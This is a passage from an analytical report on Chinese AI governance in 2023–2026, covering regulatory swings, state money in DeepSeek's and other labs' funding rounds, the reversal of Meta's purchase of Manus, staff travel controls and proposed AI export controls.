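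AI developers still face a heavy regulatory burden. When Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors that it had to comply with at least half a dozen sets of AI-related rules. Any failure to comply could have "significant legal, financial and operational consequences", according to *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star.

### Why the leadership changed course

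China's economy had weakened sharply before the July 2023 plan came out. Growth fell from 8.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, the second-lowest rate in at least forty years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Protests against pandemic lockdowns broke out in November 2022. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Private investment fell 0.2% in the first half of 2023, while state investment rose 8.1%, Beijing Review (2023) reported.

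The investment figure is a poor measure of fear among technology founders, because many of China's largest property developers are private and the property market was in crisis. But the crackdown did cost technology firms more than $1 trillion in market value, according to *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, The Strategist's interview with Zhang.

The timing and breadth of the softening are consistent with economic pressure as a cause. The first signals came during the slowdown of 2022. In July 2023 the NDRC said the 31-point plan responded to firms' difficulties and an urgent need to "boost confidence". Most of the plan covers issues such as late payments, bank loans and market access, which affect furniture makers as much as technology companies.

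Fear of falling behind American AI cannot explain how the change began, because ChatGPT came out seven months after the April 2022 guideline. Regulators first reacted to ChatGPT by tightening control. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant not to offer it on their platforms. In April 2023 the CAC proposed very strict rules for generative AI.

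Competition with the United States helps explain why regulators went easier on AI. Zhang argues that American limits on chip exports made the Chinese government even less willing to regulate AI strictly. Economic officials were also gaining influence over AI policy. The NDRC signed the final rules second, after the CAC and before five other bodies, and the order of signatures is one sign of an agency's standing. The technological and economic pressures therefore worked together, and their effects are hard to measure separately.

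The leadership may also have ended the campaign because it had achieved its aims. By July 2023 Jack Ma had given up control of Ant, and Didi had delisted from New York. PYMNTS had already credited the antitrust measures with "substantial results" in 2022. Zhang, however, told The Strategist that the crackdown had few if any positive outcomes. She thinks it strengthened the dominance of the largest firms and drove investors away from consumer technology. On her evidence, the campaign largely failed to increase competition. It was much more successful at securing obedience, which may have been the leadership's main aim.

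The leadership tried to restore confidence with a 31-point plan, a new law and a meeting with Xi. Economic weakness explains these efforts better than the campaign's success does, because success alone would not have required them. The obedience the leadership had already secured helps to explain why it felt able to stop the campaign, and it kept the powers to start another.

### What the theories predict for a confident China

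The Carnegie Endowment attributes the cycle to two factors, economic growth and the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology. Both were high in 2021, when Chinese companies dominated the global facial recognition market, and the leadership felt able to discipline China's largest firms. Both had fallen by the end of 2022. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, confidence recovered but the economy stayed weak. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier.

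On this account, confident leaders will want more control over AI firms, but a weak economy may hold them back, so controls should tighten if growth improves. Only a few turning points are available to test the theory, and one fits imperfectly because Carnegie dates the looser period from late 2022, months after the first signals of easing.

Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, puts more weight on how the bureaucracy works, tracing sharp policy changes to a system that concentrates power in top leaders but leaves them short of information. Bad news reaches them late, if at all, so problems build up before they act. Agencies then go too far, as they did in late 2020, and news of the damage also travels slowly, which delays the next reversal.

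Zhang expects the lenient period for AI to last a long time. She notes that the state has invested in AI companies, supplied them with data and bought their products, so it has a lot to lose from strict regulation. In 2024 she told Hendrix that regulation would stay very lax "until something really bad happened". On this view, an accident could end the leniency suddenly, even in a weak economy, but technological confidence would not be enough to end it.

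Under Carnegie's theory, a successful AI developer could bring tighter control on itself, because its success could make the leadership more confident. Under Zhang's, the main danger to the developer is a disaster, possibly at another company, followed by an excessive official reaction.

Events since 2025 give some support to both. New rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and the 2026 controls on capital, staff and technology leaving China came after the country's AI had caught up with its rivals, as Carnegie's theory would predict. They also came while growth was slowing, so economic weakness has restrained the leadership less than in 2023.

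Self-driving cars fit Zhang's theory better. The Star reported that Chinese carmakers expected approval for certain autonomous driving systems in 2025, but that regulators slowed the process after a Xiaomi car using its assisted-driving mode crashed that March, killing three students. This response was much milder than the campaign that followed Ma's speech.

In January 2026 Xi warned that AI must not "spiral out of control" and urged officials to anticipate problems rather than wait for a crisis. In April the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for chatbots that offer sustained emotional interaction, according to a University of Cologne blog. If officials keep acting this early, smaller and more frequent restrictions could replace the sudden swings that Zhang describes.

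Companies can sometimes soften such rules before they take effect. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told The New York Times that some influential technology companies had succeeded in changing policies at the draft stage.

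## DeepSeek and the state money in start-up AI labs

The party-state can also gain influence over a firm by investing in it. DeepSeek offered little opportunity for this at first because it relied on funding from its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. In 2026 it raised more than 156 billion yuan (about $23 billion) in two rounds, with nearly a fifth coming from state investors.

### Why DeepSeek took outside money

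DeepSeek's success made it harder for Liang to keep funding the company himself. After the R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, computing costs rose and competition for researchers grew, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026). Guo Daya, a main contributor to the R1 paper, left for ByteDance, and Wang Bingxuan, a veteran of the training team, left for Tencent. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek的悖论* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek wanted outside investors partly to set a clear value on its shares. Staff would then know what their stock options were worth and have more reason to stay.

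The Information, a technology news site, reported in June 2026 that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had "spooked" DeepSeek and prompted the fundraising. DeepSeek was short of computing power. The Chinese outlet LatePost estimated in December 2025 that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), this was a small fraction of what China's largest cloud companies had. None of these accounts mentions officials pressing DeepSeek to take investors.

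At an online meeting in May, Liang repeatedly told the investors that DeepSeek was still pursuing AGI and had no interest in anything that did not make its models more intelligent, according to a source in Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). In remarks quoted by 虎嗅网 from around the same time, Liang said the lab had started with no more money than others, no chips and no reputation. He added that its first few dozen employees had never thought about listing the company.

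He also argued that giving models away did not hurt the business, because DeepSeek set its prices to recover its costs in ten months. Huxiu (虎嗅网) doubted that enough customers were paying to cover computing costs of around 10 billion yuan a year. Figures reported by The Information support that doubt. DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, and it was still losing money.

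DeepSeek raised about 330 times that seven-month revenue in the two funding rounds. Some of the money will pay for equipment to serve customers, but most of the investment makes sense only if DeepSeek's future models are worth far more than its current ones. Few other Chinese investments fit the definition of an AGI bet as closely.

### The June round

DeepSeek's funding round closed in mid-June at just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang himself was the largest investor, with 20 billion. Tencent put in 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and the online retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital 3 billion each. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, contributed 1 billion, or about 2% of the total. According to early reports, the state was expected to lead the round. In May, Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom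 are increasingly powered by state money*, named a different state fund as the lead investor, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which finances Chinese chipmakers.

The commercial investors did not buy shares in DeepSeek itself. Tencent's money, for example, took this route:

1. Tencent paid into Hangzhou Chengli, a limited partnership set up for the round.
2. Hangzhou Chengli bought shares in DeepSeek's operating company.
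3. Tencent became entitled to part of any profit on those shares, but the partnership's manager decides how to vote them.
4. The manager is a company called Hangzhou Chengce, which also runs the partnership for the second round, as 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reported. Liang owns 99% of it, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*.

The commercial investors also agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. In return they got access to financial information and priority in later rounds. The national AI fund received better terms. It bought its shares directly, kept its voting rights and can sell whenever it finds a buyer.

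The terms came from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and Reuters could not immediately verify them (*China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, 2026). Company records later confirmed the ownership structure. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reported that Hangzhou Chengli and the national AI fund became shareholders on 14 July, with 8.52% and 0.28% respectively. Those records do not include voting rights or lock-ups, so the evidence for them is still the press reports.

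### What a 0.28% vote can do

Reports of DeepSeek's value after the June round range from about 320 billion to 400 billion yuan. At 351 billion, the national AI fund's stake works out as follows:

1 billion ÷ 351 billion ≈ 0.28%

A valuation of 351 billion yuan matches the company register. At 400 billion yuan, the figure a source gave Jiang, the fund's 1 billion yuan would have bought only 0.25%. The lower valuation also fits the rest of the 51-billion-yuan round. It would make Hangzhou Chengli's 8.52% worth about 30 billion yuan, the amount left after subtracting Liang's 20 billion and the fund's 1 billion.

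If the fund votes in proportion to its shares, it cannot pass or block any decision on its own. Under Chinese company law, a company of this type needs two-thirds of the votes to change its charter, raise its capital or merge, so a shareholder needs more than a third to block such a step. The fund held 0.28% in June and would need about 120 times that stake.

As a direct shareholder, the fund can read the minutes of shareholders' meetings and the company's financial reports, however small its stake. Tencent is a partner in Hangzhou Chengli and holds no shares directly, so its access to information depends on what it negotiated. The fund can also put an objection on record, and Liang might take it seriously because other parts of the central government could share it.

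The golden shares in ByteDance's and Weibo's subsidiaries show that a small stake can carry much more power if the charter grants a board seat or a veto. No such right is publicly known at DeepSeek, though a private shareholder agreement could contain one. 虎嗅网 sees the exception for the national AI fund as a sign of how much the state cares about computing power, and describes the fund's vote as a channel for decisions in that area. But it cites no deal term that limits the vote to computing or gives it extra weight there.

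### The October round

DeepSeek began a second funding round in July with a target of 50 billion yuan, which it later doubled. By October it had raised 105.5 billion yuan, or about $16 billion, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount. The details come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, which 智东西 summarised in Chinese.

According to that summary, one reason for the larger target was the price of chips. While DeepSeek was raising the money, the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million in China, more than five times the price in most other countries. With the entire round, DeepSeek could buy about 7,000 of these servers at the old price but only 5,550 at the new one, or over 11,000 fewer chips. American export limits and a worldwide shortage of memory chips had made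 advanced computing power scarce in China.

DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case investors lost interest in AI. Shares in its listed rivals MiniMax and Zhipu had already dropped sharply, partly because early investors became free to sell.

State investors supplied about 27% of the October round, up from 2% in June. Most of them joined a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, together with Tencent, CATL and other companies. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, listed each partner's share from company records. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.57% of the partnership, which implies a total of about 104.5 billion and gives a rough figure for each state investor:

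| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate sum (yuan) |
|---|---:|---:|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8 billion |
| Citic Securities | 7.65% | 8 billion |
| China Life, through a linked fund | 4.78% | 5 billion |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3 billion |
| CICC, an investment bank, through two vehicles | 1.91% | 2 billion |
| A fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 billion |

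The national AI fund invested another 1 billion yuan directly. Adding this to the sums in the table gives 28.7 billion, or 27% of the round, in line with The Information's figure.

The main terms stayed the same. Investors in the partnership again received no voting rights, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). It is unclear whether the five-year lock-up also applied. The national AI fund's second investment raised its voting stake to 0.39%. Without it, the new shares would have diluted that stake to about 0.23%.

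State investors bought nearly 5% of DeepSeek across both rounds, but more than nine-tenths of that stake carries no voting rights. China Mobile reportedly paid about four times the national AI fund's total across the two rounds, but it has no voting rights.

State investors had little room to bargain for more. 杨 reported that one stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. Investors who asked for changes were mostly told that the terms were not negotiable. DeepSeek also vetted the funds' backers and turned down at least one whom several fund managers had wanted to bring in. China Mobile and the others seem to have wanted a stake in DeepSeek more than DeepSeek needed any one of them.

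Boyu Capital put 3.5 billion yuan into the October round. Its earlier stake in Ant had reportedly troubled officials because of the firm's links to a former leader's family. Other investors put in money through several layers of intermediaries, as some of Ant's did. One fund run by Monolith, a Beijing investment firm, holds money from 13 listed companies, including a bubble-tea chain and a mining group. Officials did not stop the round, even if they objected to some of DeepSeek's investors.

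### How much of DeepSeek Liang owns and controls

Published figures for Liang's stake in DeepSeek run from about a quarter to more than four-fifths. The lowest counts only shares in his own name. Company records give the following shareholders after 17 November 2026, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026):

| Direct shareholder | Stake |
|---|---:|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% |
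| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (October investors) | 17.27% |
| Hangzhou Chengli (June investors) | 7.04% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% |

Liang also owns shares indirectly. 虎嗅网 put his total stake at 84.29% in July, WireScreen put it at 81.6% in August, and IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) put it at about 67.42% in November. The last two figures are consistent because DeepSeek issued new shares between them, raising its registered capital from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan, which would have cut a stake of 81.6% to 67.4%. The 84.29% figure starts from the 34% that Liang held directly before the June round. The shares issued in that round would have cut it to about 77%, which still does not match WireScreen's figure.

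虎嗅网 also reported that Liang held all the votes, which can't be exactly right if the national AI fund has a vote, as the same article says. If Liang directs the votes of Ningbo Cheng'en as well as the two investor partnerships, he now controls about 99.6% of the votes.

Liang's company, Hangzhou Chengce, provided 0.0001% of the October partnership's capital but, as its manager, votes the partnership's 17.27% stake in DeepSeek. The 31 outside investors provided almost all of the money and have no say in how that stake is voted.

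### Moonshot, Zhipu, StepFun and MiniMax

State investors are harder to see at Moonshot AI. None of the 13 direct shareholders in its Beijing operating company is a government body. WireScreen calculated the company's look-through ownership by tracing each shareholder back through funds and partnerships to its final owners. For example, if a venture fund owned 10% of a start-up and a city finance bureau had supplied 30% of the fund's money, the bureau's look-through stake would be 3%.

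In August 2026 this method led to 18 government bodies that together held 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company. The largest stakes belonged to these bodies:

- the national pension fund, 7.4%
- Shenzhen's finance bureau, 2.7%
- the central agency that oversees state-owned companies, 1.3%
- the city government of Yangzhou, 1%
- the Shanghai agency that oversees the city's state-owned companies, 0.8%

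Thirteen other provincial, city and district offices each held between 0.1% and 0.6%. WireScreen counted state-owned enterprises, government guidance funds and state-linked insurers separately, so the 18.1% figure may understate the state's interest.

The figure probably overstates state power over Moonshot, though. A venture fund's manager normally decides how to vote its shares, and the pension fund or city bureau behind it may only collect the returns. The 18 bodies also answer to different governments with different interests, so they are unlikely to vote their 18.1% as a bloc. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8% of the same company.

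The 18.1% figure also covers only part of the group. Chinese company records do not show who owns Moonshot's offshore parent. If contracts pass the Beijing company's profits up to that parent, an 18.1% stake in the Beijing company could be worth much less than 18.1% of the group.

Look-through figures can also mislead when shareholders are nominees. WireScreen attributes 1.7% of DeepSeek to Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, and 1.0% to his co-founder Xu Chenye, and describes these stakes as personal exposure. But Tencent's 10 billion yuan investment in June would have bought about 2.8% of DeepSeek, close to the two men's combined 2.7%. Ma and Xu may well own the investing company only on paper, as employees do at Weibo's operating company. WireScreen warns that such nominee arrangements can separate ownership from control.

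Zhipu's state shareholders are easier to identify because the company is listed. Its prospectus shows that government bodies hold 4.9% and Tsinghua University holds another 3.5%. Eight shareholders who have agreed to act together hold 30.2%, so the government bodies would have little chance of outvoting them.

StepFun is closer to its home city's government. State investment vehicles from Shanghai joined its January 2026 funding round, along with China Life and Pudong Venture Capital, which is named after a Shanghai district. The round reportedly raised $717 million, according to Lazarus. The size of each investor's stake was still unknown in August, because StepFun had changed its legal form in April and WireScreen was waiting for the new shareholder register.

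MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has kept control by a different method: his companies' shares carry extra votes. When MiniMax listed in January 2026, they had 72.1% of the votes. After a sale of new stock in July, they owned 22.7% of the shares. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%.

### The state's share of Chinese private equity

These labs raise money in a market where most capital comes from the state. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that the data company Zerone tracked in Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. Committed capital is money that investors have promised to funds, which use it to buy stakes in companies. It passes through national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned companies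 and privately managed funds.

The 90% figure covers every industry and leaves out money that reaches a company without going through a fund, such as Liang's 20 billion yuan, so it does not show how much of China's AI start-ups the state owns. Even in DeepSeek's October round, the state's share was less than a third of the market-wide figure. The best-known labs can attract investors that most start-ups cannot, including Tencent and CATL.

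The state's share can also grow without the state spending more. If state investors had committed 79 of every 100 yuan in 2021 and kept committing the same amount, their share would have reached 90% once everyone else's commitments fell from 21 yuan to about 9. Chen thinks the government expanded its role as Western venture capital and Chinese private wealth retreated.

Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data cited by Lazarus. Meanwhile, total investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell from a peak of $23.3 billion in 2021 to between $10 billion and $11 billion a year from 2024. DeepSeek's two rounds together raised about as much as the whole sector did in 2021.

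Foreign money has also become harder to get. The United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and the NDRC reportedly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance in April 2026 to get clearance before taking American capital. Founders who dislike state investors therefore have fewer alternatives than they did in 2021.

### How state money could become leverage

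An AI lab has to raise money repeatedly, so state investors can influence it by deciding whether to join the next round. Suppose a start-up has spent its first billion yuan and needs another billion from five funds. If four of those funds get most of their capital from provincial and city governments, officials who dislike the start-up's plans could ask the fund managers not to invest. They could do this without owning any of its shares, and the founder might never learn why the funds declined.

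State-owned investors can also be suppliers and sales partners. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services and have many business customers, as 刘 points out, and SMIC makes chips. If DeepSeek came to rely on China Mobile to reach customers, a threat to end the partnership could influence it more than a shareholder vote. But ending it would also hurt China Mobile, which has invested 8 billion yuan in DeepSeek.

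DeepSeek's planned listing gives regulators a different kind of influence, because they could delay it. The company has hired Citic Securities, one of its state-linked investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies. According to reports cited by 刘, it plans to file its prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. The June investors can sell before their five years are up only if DeepSeek lists, so a delay would keep their money locked in. Regulators used their power over listings against Ant, and they would have it over DeepSeek even if the state had never invested in the company.

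State money probably gives officials less influence over DeepSeek than over most start-ups. More investors wanted shares than DeepSeek would accept, Liang could pay for much of the June round himself, and the lab now has a large reserve. Officials could also influence DeepSeek before the state owned any of it. Zhejiang province was reportedly screening its potential investors more than a year before the June round, and some of its staff need approval to travel abroad regardless of who holds shares.

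The two funding rounds are evidence against the idea that wariness of powerful private firms keeps the state from betting on AGI. Liang told investors that AGI came before everything else, and state investors then supplied nearly 30 billion yuan on terms that left him in charge. 杨 reported that many of the investors also took support for China's own AI models into account. But the lab's aims matched national policy, so the generous terms are weak evidence of how the investors would treat a founder who defied that policy.

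No state investor is publicly known to have used its stake to change the research plans of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or StepFun. StepFun would be a better place than DeepSeek to look for such pressure, since it has depended on Shanghai's backing and has far less money in reserve.

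## Manus and the new controls on capital, staff and technology leaving China

Manus is a start-up whose AI agent browses the web, writes code and carries out other tasks for its users. Unlike DeepSeek's founder, who stayed in China and raised money there on his own terms, the founders of Manus moved their company to Singapore and sold it to Meta for about $2 billion. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered the parties to undo the sale. Chinese authorities also placed new limits that year on the capital, staff and technology of other AI companies.

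### The sale and its reversal

Manus began in Wuhan and Beijing. After it released its agent in March 2025, Chinese state media celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm O'Melveny. But Manus had not trained its own model. Crellin (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that its agent ran on Western language models.

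In April 2025 Manus's parent company raised $75 million at a valuation of about $500 million. The American venture firm Benchmark led the round, and Tencent and two Chinese venture firms, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), also invested. A few months later Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of its roughly 120 staff in China, according to *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (Song, 2026). The move helped Manus avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad.

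Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025 and said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership". On 8 January a commerce ministry spokesperson said officials would check whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China.

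On 27 April, the NDRC published a one-sentence order prohibiting foreign investment in Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw from the acquisition. It gave no reasons. Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" and said it expected an appropriate resolution.

At the start of June, Meta reportedly cut off Manus's staff from its internal data and told its own employees not to start new projects on Manus (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). The founders were then trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. A week later, The Business Times, relaying a report by The Information, described a larger plan in which early investors including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent would pay Meta $2 billion (*Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026).

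Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again. It said it would delete some users' data from after Meta's purchase and asked them to back it up first. On 1 September it resumed business as a separate company under its founders Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

The best evidence on who owns Manus now comes from a person close to the company, who told Caixin that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and other former main shareholders had bought the shares back for $2 billion (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). The size of each investor's stake and the founders' share are not public. Benchmark reportedly did not take part, which would leave the Chinese investors with a larger share than before. Manus planned to become a joint venture registered in China and then list in Hong Kong, but it is unclear whether it has changed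 its registration.

The investors may have benefited from the reversal. According to iFeng's *一觉醒来，Manus要被国内大佬买回来了* (2026), HSG and ZhenFund had already distributed the proceeds of the first sale to their own backers and planned to use newly raised money for the buyback. Manus's annualized revenue was about $100 million when Meta bought it and $400 million to $500 million by June. Meta had therefore paid about 20 times annual revenue, while the old shareholders could buy the company back for four or five times annual revenue.

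Song is less optimistic about Manus itself. During the eight months after the sale, large AI developers built agents into their own products and open-source tools made agents easier to copy. The revenue figures suggest that customers had not deserted Manus by June, but much of its revenue growth came while Meta owned it.

### How the security review reached a Singapore company

O’Melveny reconstructs the legal basis from the wording of the order and from the fact that the NDRC's security-review office issued it:

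1. The review rules, which date from 2021, cover direct and indirect foreign investments that may affect national security. They apply to defence and to "important sectors", including internet services and key technologies. Lawyers generally read this as including AI.
2. Officials can call in a deal that nobody reported to them. They can then attach conditions to it or prohibit it.
3. The order refers to the Manus "project" and does not name a particular company. O’Melveny infers that the NDRC looked past the Singapore registration to the business that Manus had built in China.
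4. On this reading, Meta invested indirectly in a Chinese business when it bought the Singapore company.

The third step is the most debatable, because Manus had closed its Chinese offices months before the sale. *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, describes the NDRC's approach as "substance-over-form" and says that officials examined where the technology originated and how the intellectual property had moved offshore. The published order contains no such analysis, so outsiders cannot check this account.

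Other laws would have suited the NDRC's purpose less well. According to O'Melveny, rules on technology exports and data transfers do not let regulators reverse a change of ownership. An antitrust case would have taken longer and required evidence of harm to competition, and the market regulator would have had to publish its reasons. The security review allowed officials to act quickly without explaining their decision. O'Melveny says this was the first time they had used it to undo a completed deal.

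The legal analysis also does not explain why companies in California and Singapore obeyed. They probably did so partly because Manus's chief executive was reportedly unable to leave China and several of its former investors do business there. Singapore offered little resistance. Its position, according to Caixin, was that the affair had broken no local law and that Singapore respected other countries' security concerns.

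CGTN (2026) presented the order as a standard application of existing law that did not target any country or company, and quoted an analyst who said that clearer rules were making the business environment more predictable. The rules may be getting clearer, but the order did little to clarify them. A founder reading it cannot tell whether the NDRC cared most about Manus's Chinese founders, its code or its former offices, and so cannot know which of these to change.

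Chinese authorities have since made it harder to repeat Manus's move. Article 13 of the outbound-investment regulation that took effect in July 2026 covers technology that a company puts into a foreign business in return for shares, according to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*. A founder who transferred Chinese-developed code to a new Singapore company for shares would have to follow the technology-export rules. Officials have also investigated whether other AI start-ups that moved abroad broke export-control law, according to sources cited by The Straits Times.

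### American capital and offshore registration

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports, without naming its source, that in late April 2026 the NDRC and other agencies told leading AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American capital in their next funding rounds unless they had prior clearance. The Straits Times partly supports this account, citing one person who told Reuters that at meetings with AI companies in the early summer, officials had raised possible new measures on who could fund start-ups. If officials were still discussing such measures then, there was probably no general rule in April, only instructions to particular companies.

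The United States already restricts such investment, so the guidance mainly affects American investment that US rules still allow.

Officials are also pushing companies to give up their offshore holding structures, mostly by making it harder to list with them. The Next Web reported that Moonshot and several other start-ups were considering moving their registration back to mainland China after the Manus order and signals that offshore-registered companies would have more trouble getting domestic listings approved. The securities regulator's long delays for companies with VIEs are firmer evidence of the same pressure. No known rule requires every AI start-up to dismantle its offshore parent.

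The Manus order also made an offshore parent less useful to founders. If American investment needs clearance and the NDRC can reverse a foreign sale anyway, the structure offers fewer benefits to justify the delays.

### Passports and travel approval

DeepSeek was the first company publicly known to have staff under travel controls. Its staff began handing over their passports in March 2025, two months after the release of R1. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. Officials feared that researchers would leak technical details, that American companies would acquire valuable intellectual property, or that the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips.

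After the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that the controls had spread to more private AI companies. According to The Next Web's summary, employers were asking senior engineers and researchers to hand over their passports because their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. Some employers presented this as company policy and others as official guidance.

The travel controls are better established than the guidance on American capital because the two newspapers reported them, although both relied on unnamed people. The number of researchers affected is much less certain. The legal basis is also unclear. Officials normally have to give written reasons for an exit ban, but an engineer who hands a passport to an employer may never receive any.

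### The export-control proposal

The proposed export controls are the best documented of the new measures. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry published a plan to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Public consultation ran until 15 November. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. They must also register before a foreign party gains ownership or control of a listed technology held in China, so officials could now notice a company in Manus's position before a sale.

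The proposal followed months of talks with companies. In early summer, officials discussed limits on foreign access to both closed and open models, and one source said the officials had also considered making leaks of proprietary AI technology a national-security offence. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that in July the ministry was also consulting on chip designs and training data. Legal experts at a roundtable in May had gone further, suggesting that China keep its most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to domestic use.

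The published proposal is much milder for most commercial uses. The table draws on Xinhua, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Companies may export a "restricted" technology with a licence.

| Activity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Exporting a large model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
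| Exporting agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure | Banned |
| Exporting AI technology that generates and alters malicious code | Banned |
| Installing a restricted model on a customer's systems abroad | Needs a licence |
| Running a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Making AI technology open source | Automatic licence |
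| Selling access to a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | Not an export |

A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster gave three thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or performance among the world's top ten. The first is high by the standards of Chinese start-ups. If each of DeepSeek's estimated 20,000 H800-equivalent chips averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable rate for large training runs, the calculation would be:

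10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

DeepSeek would have had to use all its chips on one model for almost five months to reach the threshold. The top-ten threshold is harder to plan around because a developer cannot know a model's ranking before training it, and a rival's release could change the ranking at any time.

Companies seem to have influenced the proposal. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations said that some controls had changed after the first draft and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The commerce ministry also told reporters that it had listened to major companies. Both accounts come from participants in the process, but the difference between the limits reported in July and the October text supports them.

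The state-affiliated account also reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration within a week and could release and license their models abroad. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. If the report is accurate, the controls did not delay two of China's leading labs for long.

### Security reasons and the risk of a chill

The commerce ministry mainly justifies the export controls by arguing that criminals or hostile groups could use some AI technologies to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies or government systems. Sources told Reuters that Chinese officials also feared Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, against China.

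American policy helps the Chinese government justify its controls. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models from foreign nationals, but later relaxed the restrictions. Cui Fan, an economist quoted by Global Times, defended the export list as a way to stop other countries "cherry-picking" Chinese technology while they restrict China's research.

These arguments justify controls on hacking tools better than they justify the Manus order. Manus relied on Western models, and Song thinks its technical framework was fairly easy to copy. DeepSeek can publish models that anyone in the world may download, yet its researchers have had to hand in their passports. If officials mainly feared that foreigners would learn how Chinese AI works, they would have more reason to stop companies from publishing models than to stop the sale of Manus. They seem to care at least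 as much about who owns AI companies and where their best people work. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, described the order as a sign that China regards AI talent and capabilities as a security asset.

O'Melveny warns that the order will probably have a "chilling effect" on cross-border deals involving AI companies of Chinese origin, wherever they are now based. Buyers can expect longer reviews, and some might approach the NDRC before completing a purchase. The firm advises clients on such deals, so it has an interest in stressing the risks, but Meta's having to give up a company it had already integrated shows that the risk to foreign buyers is real.

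The order's effect on founders is less certain, because nobody has measured how many have changed their plans. Some may decide that Singapore no longer offers protection and build their companies in China from the start. Others may leave China earlier, before they write any code, since O'Melveny thinks Chinese technology, founders or research facilities could each bring a company within the NDRC's reach.

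### What closes and what opens for an AGI bet

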